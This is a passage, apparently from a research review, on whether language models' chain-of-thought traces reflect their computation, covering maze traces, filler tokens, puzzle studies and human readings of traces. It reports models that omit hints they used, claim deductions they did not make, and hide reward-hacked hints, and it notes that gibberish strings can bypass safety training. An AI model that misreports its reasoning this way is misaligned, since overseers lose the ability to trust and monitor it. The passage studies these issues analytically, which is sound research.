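Gurnee and colleagues describe three kinds of methods that produce sentences instead of lists. Researchers can insert an activation into a new prompt and have the model describe it. They can train a model, called an "activation oracle", to answer questions about activations. Or they can train one network to turn an activation into text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. All three can express relations that single words can't, but they require more resources and may produce confabulations,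 which are fluent descriptions with no basis in the activations.

When an oracle receives an activation from the Dallas prompt, it may answer that the model is thinking of Texas even if the activation contains only Dallas, because the oracle is a language model and can supply the state itself. Large probes raise the same problem, but an oracle contains far more knowledge than a probe does. One way to check the oracle's answer is to repeat the swap from Texas to California. If the oracle's answer changes to California when the model's answer changes to Sacramento, the oracle is probably describing something that the model uses.

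The third method has a built-in check, because the second network can't rebuild the activation from a text that leaves out too much. But reconstruction tests the text as a whole, so a description could contain enough information for a good reconstruction and still include a false sentence.

Labels on individual features need checking too. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) had GPT-3.5-turbo describe features in two small models, using passages that strongly activated them. They then scored each description by how well predictions based on it matched the feature's real activity. A perfect match would score 1, and a description with no predictive value would score about 0.

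In the larger model, which has 2.8 billion parameters, feature descriptions scored 0.056 on average when the prompt included worked solutions and −0.013 when it didn't. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting produces more interpretable features in the larger model. But 0.056 is still close to zero. A few descriptions scored around 0.6 and were useful, but a typical one was almost no help in predicting when its feature would be active.

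Chen and colleagues also moved features from runs with worked solutions into runs without them. This made the correct answer more likely in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. They interpret this as evidence that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful. But they took the activations from the last token of the input and never compared them with any reasoning that the model wrote. The experiment shows that worked examples change the computation in a useful way, but it doesn't show whether the model's written reasoning matches that computation.

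The J-lens avoids labels of this kind because a formula selects the words, but people still have to decide what a word indicates about the model. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the readings anyway, and "damn" appeared alongside it in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its failure, but they note that the instruction alone might have produced the word.

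## Correct answers from invalid or meaningless traces

Comparing a trace with a model's activations is difficult partly because people have to interpret both. On some artificial tasks, a program can at least check whether each step of the trace is correct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write out a search through a maze before giving the route. They scored the search and the route separately, and found that a model can learn to give correct routes after a search that has nothing to do with the maze.

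### A search that a program can check

Each maze was a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls. A training example contained a maze, the steps that an algorithm called A* took to solve it, and the resulting route. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the number of moves it would take to get from n to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbours to the list until it reaches the goal.

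Take a much smaller grid, with a wall between the start and the goal:

| (0,1) free | (1,1) free | (2,1) free |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) start | (1,0) wall | (2,0) goal |

The trace has a "create" entry when A* adds a cell to the list and a "close" entry when A* explores it. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates, then g, then h:

create 0 0 c0 c2, close 0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3, close 0 1 c1 c3
create 1 1 c2 c2, close 1 1 c2 c2
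create 2 1 c3 c1, close 2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0, close 2 0 c4 c0

The route is up, right, right, down. Suppose a model writes "create 1 0 c1 c1" at the start of the second line. Cell (1,0) is a wall, so the trace is invalid. If the model still gives that route, its answer is correct.

The researchers' checker replayed each trace and rejected it at the first illegal step. It also rejected a trace if the search led to a different route from the one the model gave. A route counted as correct if it reached the goal through free cells, even if it wasn't the shortest.

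The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they began with no knowledge of mazes or English. One trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm. It gave a correct route for 79.9 per cent of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7 per cent of those correct routes came with a valid trace. This result is hard to reconcile with the "pronounced lack of correlation" that Valmeekam and colleagues describe between correct solutions and valid traces, especially since a single error among hundreds of steps makes a trace invalid.

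Their description fits harder mazes better. Another model was trained on mazes that took A* 1,000 to 3,500 tokens to solve. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 per cent of its correct routes had valid traces. On mazes that took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, that share fell to 51.8 per cent, and accuracy fell from 67.8 to 16.2 per cent.

Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model trained on grids with randomly placed walls from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent on such grids, but the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, that share stayed above 97 per cent on Wilson mazes after reinforcement learning.

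### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then kept each training maze and its correct route, but replaced its A* trace with one from a different maze. Models trained this way write out a search through some other maze, then give a route through the maze they were given. None of their traces passed the checker. The table shows how often the routes were correct. Depth-first mazes have many long corridors and no loops, while caves have loops and open chambers.

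| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson mazes | Depth-first mazes | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, the swapped traces raised accuracy from 10 to 83.3 per cent, so a trace can help a great deal without being about the problem. The researchers also stress that swapped traces worked better outside the training distribution. This is clear for the models trained on random walls, but the gap between those models was almost as large on the kind of grid they had trained on. For the models trained on Wilson mazes, swapped traces led by 11.7 per cent to zero on caves and had no advantage on depth-first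 mazes.

The models with correct traces may have done worse partly because carrying out a search is probably harder than imitating the look of one. In 31 per cent of the traces from the random-walls model, the first error was malformed text, compared with 4 per cent for its swapped counterpart.

Swapping some of the traces in a smaller training set lowered accuracy at first, but accuracy recovered as the swapped share approached 100 per cent. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If every trace is irrelevant, a model can learn to ignore what the text means and use the extra forward passes in some other way. But this doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces also ignores their meaning. To find out, researchers would have to edit a step in such a model's search and see whether the route changes.

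Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that traces need not have a meaning people can read, which leaves open that some do. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) later used the maze results as part of its argument.

The length of a trace can also mislead readers. The model trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for harder mazes of that kind, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of its traces and the length of A*'s. On grids with random walls, the correlation was 0.02.

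### What a model can compute over dots

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rows of dots did not help their model, but in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman built tasks on which such "filler tokens" do help. In one, 3SUM, the model receives a list of digit groups and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The groups 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. On lists of 12 groups, a model with 34 million parameters got 66 per cent right when it answered at once, which is close to guessing, and 100 per cent when dots came before the answer.

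Each dot gives the model another position for computation. One dot's activations can hold the sum of one pair while the other dots handle the other pairs, and a later layer can check for a third group that completes a sum. This works because no pair depends on another. Dots don't help in the same way when each step needs the result of the previous one. Unlike written steps, they can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, the class in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems.

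The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples had the pair sums written out in their place. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71 per cent, no better than without them. In eight of nine runs, it also failed to learn to use the dots from examples in which each step depended on earlier results. Ordinary written reasoning mostly has this kind of dependence, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots.

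Some larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer, and included a few examples in the same format. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Kimi K2, another large open-weight model. On sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21 to 24 per cent. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a spelling task and nothing on addition, so being large isn't enough for a model to benefit.

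The researchers used the logit lens to read the intermediate values from the activations at the dots. For the atomic numbers, one value appeared early in the row, the other later, and the sum just before the answer. They also copied the stored activations at the dots from one equation problem into another. The answer changed 34.7 per cent of the time, but it became the other problem's answer in only 6.4 per cent of cases. The model therefore uses what it stores at the dots, but copying the activations disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced it with the other problem's.

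### Word problems with checkable steps

A* traces look little like the reasoning people usually read. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on iGSM, a benchmark of computer-generated school mathematics problems with solutions in simple English. Palod and Kambhampati worked on both this study and the maze study. The problems are about things like the number of organs in a salt marsh's manatees, and a typical step reads "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18". The program that generates a problem records which quantities depend on which, so a checker can test whether each step uses the right ones. Numbers wrap round to zero after 22, so 21 + 18 is 16.

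The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces. They then tested them on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. The checker couldn't parse 352 of these traces, for example because a step used a symbol that the model had never defined. In 234, a step used the wrong quantity but got the same value. For example, one problem says that a number is 7 more than the owl's organs, but the model added 7 to the owl's cells instead, and both were zero. In 119, a wrong value had no effect because the model multiplied it by zero. The remaining 45 had rarer faults, and none of the 750 traces was invalid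 because of an arithmetic error.

Many of these answers were correct by luck, which is common in iGSM because quantities have only 23 possible values and about 15 per cent of the problems have the answer zero. The rate of 31.6 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. These traces are also not evidence that the model reached its answer through reasoning it left out, since it could have followed every faulty step and still arrived at the right number. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness.

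A valid trace also remained a good sign. From the researchers' counts at 23 operations, 94 per cent of the valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32 per cent of the invalid ones. (A valid trace can lead to a wrong answer because the checker doesn't verify how a step combines its quantities.)

Models trained on swapped traces did much worse on the word problems than on the mazes. Within the training range, they answered 81.7 per cent of problems correctly, which the abstract presents as high accuracy, but models trained without traces reached 87.6 per cent. On problems with 15 operations, accuracy was 19.9 per cent with swapped traces, 24.7 per cent with none and 98.8 per cent with valid ones. The researchers suggest that the harder word problems need longer chains of dependent steps, while an unfamiliar maze still has the same 30 by 30 grid. This explanation agrees with Pfau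 and colleagues' account, in which meaningless text helps only with work that a model can do in parallel.

In another test, the researchers scrambled the words of only the first few sentences in each training trace. Scrambling 10 per cent of the sentences hardly affected accuracy. With 30 per cent scrambled, the model still got 74.9 per cent of the 15-operation problems right. No trace from either model passed the checker, but the scrambled part still contained the names and values, so the model could have retrieved them from there. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the computational state that tokens carry from their meaning when read as English. The scrambled traces seem to carry that state even in the parts that are unreadable.

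Puduppully and colleagues also questioned an earlier reading of iGSM traces. The benchmark's creators had found that models compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. But every training question asks for the last quantity in a chain, so a model that works towards the end would look as if it were planning. When the researchers asked about a different quantity, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent on problems with 20 operations. Most of the extra steps led towards the original end of the chain, as the researchers had suspected. Still, more than 96 per cent of these traces had no unnecessary steps, so the model was doing more than working towards the end.

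### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps, and large models do this too. In the Putnam problem described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer after claiming a deduction it had not made.

The broader claim, that the meaning of the steps doesn't matter, depends mostly on experiments with small models that started from random weights. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, on A* traces in English. They call the results largely consistent with their other results, because training on swapped traces raised its accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3 to 98 per cent. But training on routes alone raised it to 99.7 per cent. Compared with training on routes alone, swapped traces gave lower accuracy on four of the five kinds of maze, and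 correct traces gave higher accuracy on four. On depth-first mazes, the model scored 99.3 per cent with correct traces, 78.2 per cent with none and 76.6 per cent with swapped ones. The researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before, which would make the routes easier to learn.

Studies of latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps in activations instead of words, give sceptics some support. One such method, Coconut, feeds the model's last-layer activations back as the next input. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that altering these "latent tokens" had little effect on the answers, and concludes that they serve mainly as placeholders. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, found that latent steps matter somewhat more. In several models tested on school mathematics, erasing one of six latent steps changed 10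 to 20 per cent of the answers or more, depending on the step. Early steps often influenced the last one directly, while in models trained on written steps, each step mostly influenced the next. So latent steps needn't work like a written argument, but these findings give little reason to doubt that written steps do.

Whether the wording matters in large pretrained models remains open. Brauer and colleagues showed that such models can compute over meaningless text, so they may also compute independently of the text's meaning when they write ordinary sentences. But when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it, unlike the pattern over dots. Lanham and colleagues' tests with planted mistakes and paraphrases also suggest that their model used the text's content rather than its exact phrasing. Neither model had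 the long reinforcement learning that reasoning models receive, and in one of the maze models, that kind of training raised accuracy but made valid traces much rarer.

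## The dispute over calling the text "thinking"

The Arizona State University research group that ran the maze study prefers to call this kind of text "intermediate tokens". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that words such as "thinking" lead users to trust wrong answers and researchers to ask the wrong questions.

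They ask whether the steps lead to the answer by logic someone could follow, or whether the extra text just makes a correct answer more likely. They leave aside whether models reason as people do, which they consider hard to pin down.

### The case against the word

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing guarantees the steps in DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought are valid, because the reinforcement learning that produced the model didn't check them. The steps still look like a person's working because the model learned from human writing. The researchers think a model can learn to write "hmm" or "wait a minute" without using them for the same purpose as people.

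They then need evidence that a model can succeed without valid steps, and their main example is the maze results. They also cite their own work on question answering with Llama and Qwen models, which had already learned ordinary language. They trained some models on correct steps and others on incorrect steps, with correct answers in both cases, and the models trained on incorrect steps did better. In another group's study, a small model improved at mathematics after training on solutions full of wrong operations.

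These studies extend the maze results to pretrained models but, like those results, they do not rule out that a model trained on sound steps uses the content of those steps. Puduppully and colleagues also found, using word problems, that flawed examples do not always help.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. DeepSeek had presented R1's lengthening traces as a sign that it was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group tested a model trained on difficult mazes on grids with no maze, where A* needs hardly any search. The model often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it reached its length limit. The group also argues that R1's training method favours length in itself, because it divides the reward for an attempt evenly among its tokens. A penalty for a wrong answer is therefore smaller for each token in a long attempt.

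They allege that false trust harms users. A fluent trace can make an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, and they report that in their own experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after seeing traces or summaries of the traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues' main example of harm to research is DeepSeek's decision to retrain R1-Zero so that its traces would stop mixing languages. They say this lowered accuracy and that nobody showed it made the steps more valid. They also criticise a claim that a model trained on A* traces had become "more optimal" than A* because its traces were shorter. A* already finds the shortest route, so a shorter trace can't make the route better.

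Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that people check answers instead of traces, and that developers let models use whatever intermediate tokens work best, even ones that correspond to no word. Checking the answer is enough when the task is to find a route through a maze, but it would not help an examiner find out whether a correct answer came from a leaked answer key. Tokens without words would also remove the text that safety researchers hope to monitor. Kambhampati and colleagues consider this a smaller loss because they suspect that such monitoring is an illusion.

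### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek's paper on R1 highlighted an "aha moment", a point in a trace where the model seemed to have a sudden insight and changed its approach. Kambhampati and colleagues consider this interpretation a typical mistake. They argue that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change in internal state, but that a model has no such state. Its next forward pass differs from the previous one only because the text is one token longer.

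They are right that only the text and the activations computed from it carry over between passes. But adding text can still change those activations abruptly, as in the earlier Python 3 example. If the model writes "wait" because its activations already favour a new answer, the word does mark a change.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether such words usually mark a change. R1's expressions of second thoughts tended to follow shifts in the probe's reading on MMLU but not on GPQA. Bogdan and colleagues found evidence that expressions of doubt affect the answer, but only in one model. A single "aha" is therefore weak evidence of an insight, though it may still affect what the model does next.

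### Keeping the word and narrowing its meaning

The best reply to Kambhampati and colleagues is that "reasoning" can describe what the text does for the model, without implying that the model has experiences or that the text accurately describes its workings. In this sense, a trace is reasoning if it holds intermediate results that later steps use. People already use "memory" this way for computers, without implying that computers recall experiences.

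Barez and colleagues, who criticize treating chain of thought as explanation, describe a similar view as one alternative to their own. In this view, writing the steps may be part of the computation on hard tasks, so the text would be a partly faithful record of it. They call the direct evidence limited, but later experiments support the view. These include Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's edits to chains of lookups and the large gains from valid steps on Puduppully and colleagues' word problems.

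Kambhampati and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that the tokens improve performance, and they have no objection to studying how. They also grant that some passages may make sense to a reader, though possibly by coincidence. Their own tentative suggestion is that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and PA is the added text, a useful addition satisfies

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

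Here LLM(x) is the model's output for the input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. The added text need not be readable. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that strings of gibberish can get models to ignore their safety training. A correct partial product in a long multiplication also satisfies the inequality. Because the formula covers both cases, it can't show whether the meaning of a particular trace matters.

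People who use "reasoning" in the narrower sense risk slipping into the broader one. "The model used its reasoning to add the partial products" describes what the text did, but "Its reasoning shows that it ignored the patient's sex" assumes the text is a complete report, and the medical cases show how wrong that can be. The same caution applies to people, who can think and still be wrong about why they chose something. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their decisions.

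### How often papers make the stronger claim

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers treat traces as explanations. In a 2025 version of their survey, whose counts differ slightly from those of the version described earlier, they collected the 1,000 most recent papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts contained "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning". These dated from April 2024 to June 2025. A program retrieved the four passages in each paper most relevant to the question, and GPT-4o assigned the paper one of three labels.

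It found that 24.4 per cent of the papers built a model or dataset around chain of thought and claimed this made it interpretable. Another 3.4 per cent called chain of thought interpretable without making it central to their own system, and 72.2 per cent did neither. The first group included 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 on autonomous vehicles. The combined share of the first two groups showed no clear decline over the period.

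The researchers labelled 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83. They report that GPT-4o found a claim where they saw none in only 5 per cent of cases, so the total is probably not much too high. But their prompt told GPT-4o that chain of thought is not interpretable before asking whether the paper claimed it was, and a neutral question would have been a better test.

The labels also don't distinguish between two meanings of "interpretable". Barez and colleagues themselves describe a model that recalls a diagnosis from similar cases and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor could use that justification to check the diagnosis, even though it doesn't describe how the model found it. Some authors may have meant only that their system's output is easy to check this way.

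The survey supports Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that the assumption is common, but not their claim that the vocabulary causes it. Researchers could test the second claim by showing people the same trace under the heading "Thinking" or "Intermediate tokens" and comparing how much they trust the answer.

### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a different complaint in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They argued that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough, however much the models write. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models might have seen the older problems in training. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better.

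The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make gradually harder and whose solutions they could check with a program. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In Checker Jumping, the player makes two rows of n pieces change places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement.

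Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

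The traces got longer as the puzzles got harder, then shorter as accuracy approached zero, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was greatest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues call this a decline in "reasoning effort" and take it as a sign of a fundamental limit. Kambhampati's group warns against this kind of inference from length. A model that stops writing sooner may have abandoned the problem, or it may have accepted a wrong solution early.

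The Apple team also ran its checking programs on the candidate solutions within Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, correct solutions tended to appear late, and on the hardest puzzles none appeared. This is a reliable way to use a trace, because a program can check a list of moves no matter how the model arrived at it.

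When the prompt contained an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes as before. Difficulty also depended on more than the number of moves. Claude made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They conclude that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

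### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blaming the design of the experiments. Lawsen was plainly right that the original study had set impossible river-crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and counted every answer as a failure. The revised Apple paper leaves these out. Shojaee and colleagues respond that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, although puzzles with up to five pairs can be solved.

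Lawsen's objection about Tower of Hanoi is weaker. He argued that the models were running up against limits on the length of their output. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full answer needs roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

tokens, plus some overhead. By this formula, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550. An earlier draft had put the limit at six or seven disks, by assuming that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step.

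After correcting this, Lawsen argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and he quoted one output in which a model broke off to keep its answer from getting too long. Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of one. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is short and appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it. Still, their success shows they could state the method. Together with Apple's finding that supplying the method made no difference, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding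 one.

### Later replications

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, so a long answer can't have been the only problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

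Results on River Crossing were much better once every puzzle had a solution. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. That takes 197 crossings, but the model only has to keep track of which pair goes next, whereas in Tower of Hanoi it has to keep track of every disk.

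Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that the model used fewer tokens per request on the hardest Hanoi puzzles, and they interpret this as the model recognising that it couldn't solve them. They ran ten trials per puzzle size and didn't examine the model's activations, so this is a guess about the model's state based on the length of its text.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that small random errors build up. Its test always uses ten disks, labels them in random order so that a memorised solution won't work, and asks for only the first c moves. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in a way that fitted a model of such errors. A calculation in Lawsen's paper shows how sharp this kind of collapse can be. If each token is correct with probability 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens is entirely correct about 37 per cent of the time. If the probability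 is 0.999, this falls below 0.005 per cent.

A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results, however. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the same error rate per move would give a 66 per cent success rate with eight disks, which takes 255 moves. But its traces almost never contained a correct solution for eight disks, so errors must have become more frequent as the number of disks grew. When Apple's researchers made R1 always choose the likeliest token, it failed completely at eight disks, where it had previously succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time, so random choice between likely tokens wasn't the main cause.

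Researchers still used these puzzles in 2026. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in updating the position, which is useful if the difficulty lies in execution. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and includes Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Both studies date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they can't show where the newest models fail. The limit of about eight disks comes from tests of 2025 models and may no longer hold.

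Even for those models, the puzzles don't show that "thinking" was an illusion. Someone who can explain long division may still make a slip in a very long problem. The experiments found a serious weakness in how reliably models carried out many dependent steps, but they did not test whether the traces accurately described how the models worked.

### Six metaphors and what they predict

Kambhampati and colleagues are right that word choice carries assumptions. Common metaphors for a chain of thought imply different things about it, and the experiments described so far are relevant to each metaphor.

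| Metaphor | What it implies | What it predicts | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad | The model stores results in the text and uses them later | Changing a written result changes the answer | Editing a lookup step usually had the predicted effect in Qwen3-4B; on easy questions, cutting the trace often changed nothing |
| Showing one's work | The steps justify the answer | Correct answers come with valid steps | At 23 operations, 31.6% of correct answers to word problems had invalid traces |
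| Inner monologue | The text follows the process as it happens | Doubt in the text coincides with a change in the activations | R1's second thoughts tended to follow shifts in the probe on MMLU, but not on GPQA |
| Window | A reader can see whatever matters | If the trace doesn't mention an influence, there was none | Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the hints it used |
| Testimony | The model reports on itself, and may err or leave things out | Accuracy depends on what the model can report and what training rewards | Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its own addition; models rewarded for following wrong hints rarely mentioned them |
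| Alien mind | The process need not resemble human reasoning or language | Models can compute over text that means nothing to people | Some models improved with dots or swapped mazes; paraphrasing traces hardly affected accuracy in 2023 |

Calling the text a "scratchpad" assumes the least and fits the most results, including a trace that stores the partial products but leaves out the hint. "Showing one's work" suits a reader who wants to check an argument, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The term is misleading when the reader takes a valid proof as evidence of how the model found it.

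"Inner monologue" goes further, because it suggests that the text accompanies a stream of experience. The comparison between the J-space and a global workspace doesn't support this use of the phrase, since that comparison is about activations, not the written trace.

"Window" is most misleading when a trace leaves something out. Someone who looks through a window and sees no car can conclude that none is in view, but someone who reads a trace that doesn't mention a hint can't be as confident that the model didn't use one. "Testimony" is safer here because people already know that witnesses omit things. But a witness normally saw the event, and a model may have no access to the computation it describes. Barez and colleagues mention a closer human parallel in patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated. The hemisphere that controls speech would confidently explain actions that the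 other one had started, without knowing the real cause.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has used the title "An Alien Mind". The phrase fits reasoning carried in activations, sometimes called "neuralese", better than it fits most traces so far. But R1-Zero mixed languages in its traces, which suggests that long reinforcement learning could make traces more alien too.

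## How people read displayed reasoning

Most of the experiments so far compared a trace with the model that wrote it. A trace can also mislead because readers may see connections in the text that played no part in producing it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affected later ones. On average, participants did only slightly better than chance, but the test may have measured something narrower than the title suggests.

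### Which sentence led to which

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school mathematics problems and split the traces into sentences. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. Let q be the question, s_1 to s_(t−1) the sentences before a target sentence s_t, and M the next sentence that the model writes. The target depends on an earlier sentence s_c if and only if

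M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1)) ≉ M(q, s_1 … s_(t−1) without s_c)

As before, ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. At least one sentence must separate s_c from the target, because if the sentence right before the target were removed, the model would write it again. Another language model scored how similar the old and new targets were, and the researchers used only clear cases.

Eighty people each answered 50 questions based on these traces. Every question showed the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. Exactly one of these had changed the target when the researchers removed it, and participants had to pick that sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the replacement for the target began.

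In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the options:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence restating the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

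The correct answer is C, although option B looks like the obvious source of the 60 metres. Without C, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

Participants chose the right sentence 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. Pooling the answers helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right 40 per cent of the time. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and those with a master's did about as well as those with only a bachelor's. Scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

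### What deleting a sentence measures

The James question also shows a weakness in the test. Removing B left the target unchanged, but the model could still get the 60 metres from the question, so it may well have used B in the original run. Removing C made the model start its next sentence differently, but it may have stated the length of a sprint one sentence later. The test would count that as a dependence even if only the order of the sentences had changed.

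The way the models generated text adds to the problem. The researchers made them always choose the most likely token, so that chance could not affect the comparison. But if a model is 51 per cent likely to begin a sentence one way and 49 per cent likely to begin it another, a deletion that swaps these figures changes the sentence. Yet a deletion that lowers the probability of the more likely opening from 95 to 55 per cent has no visible effect. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by generating 100 continuations for each version and comparing the final answers.

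Even some of the questions that most people got right seem to depend on phrasing. In a problem about a dance class, the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and the crucial sentence was the model's proposal to calculate 25 per cent of 16. Without it, the model began to multiply 16 by 0.25, an equivalent calculation. Other questions test something closer to reasoning. In one about sheep, the model multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four in the target, and the crucial sentence was the statement that Seattle has 20 sheep. Most people instead chose the statement that Charleston has four times as many, a fact the trace repeated just before the target.

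The average also combines very different results for the models. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on R1's traces, well above chance, and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, which is below chance. The lower score suggests that something drew people to the wrong sentences. They may have looked for relevant facts when the test required sensitivity to phrasing.

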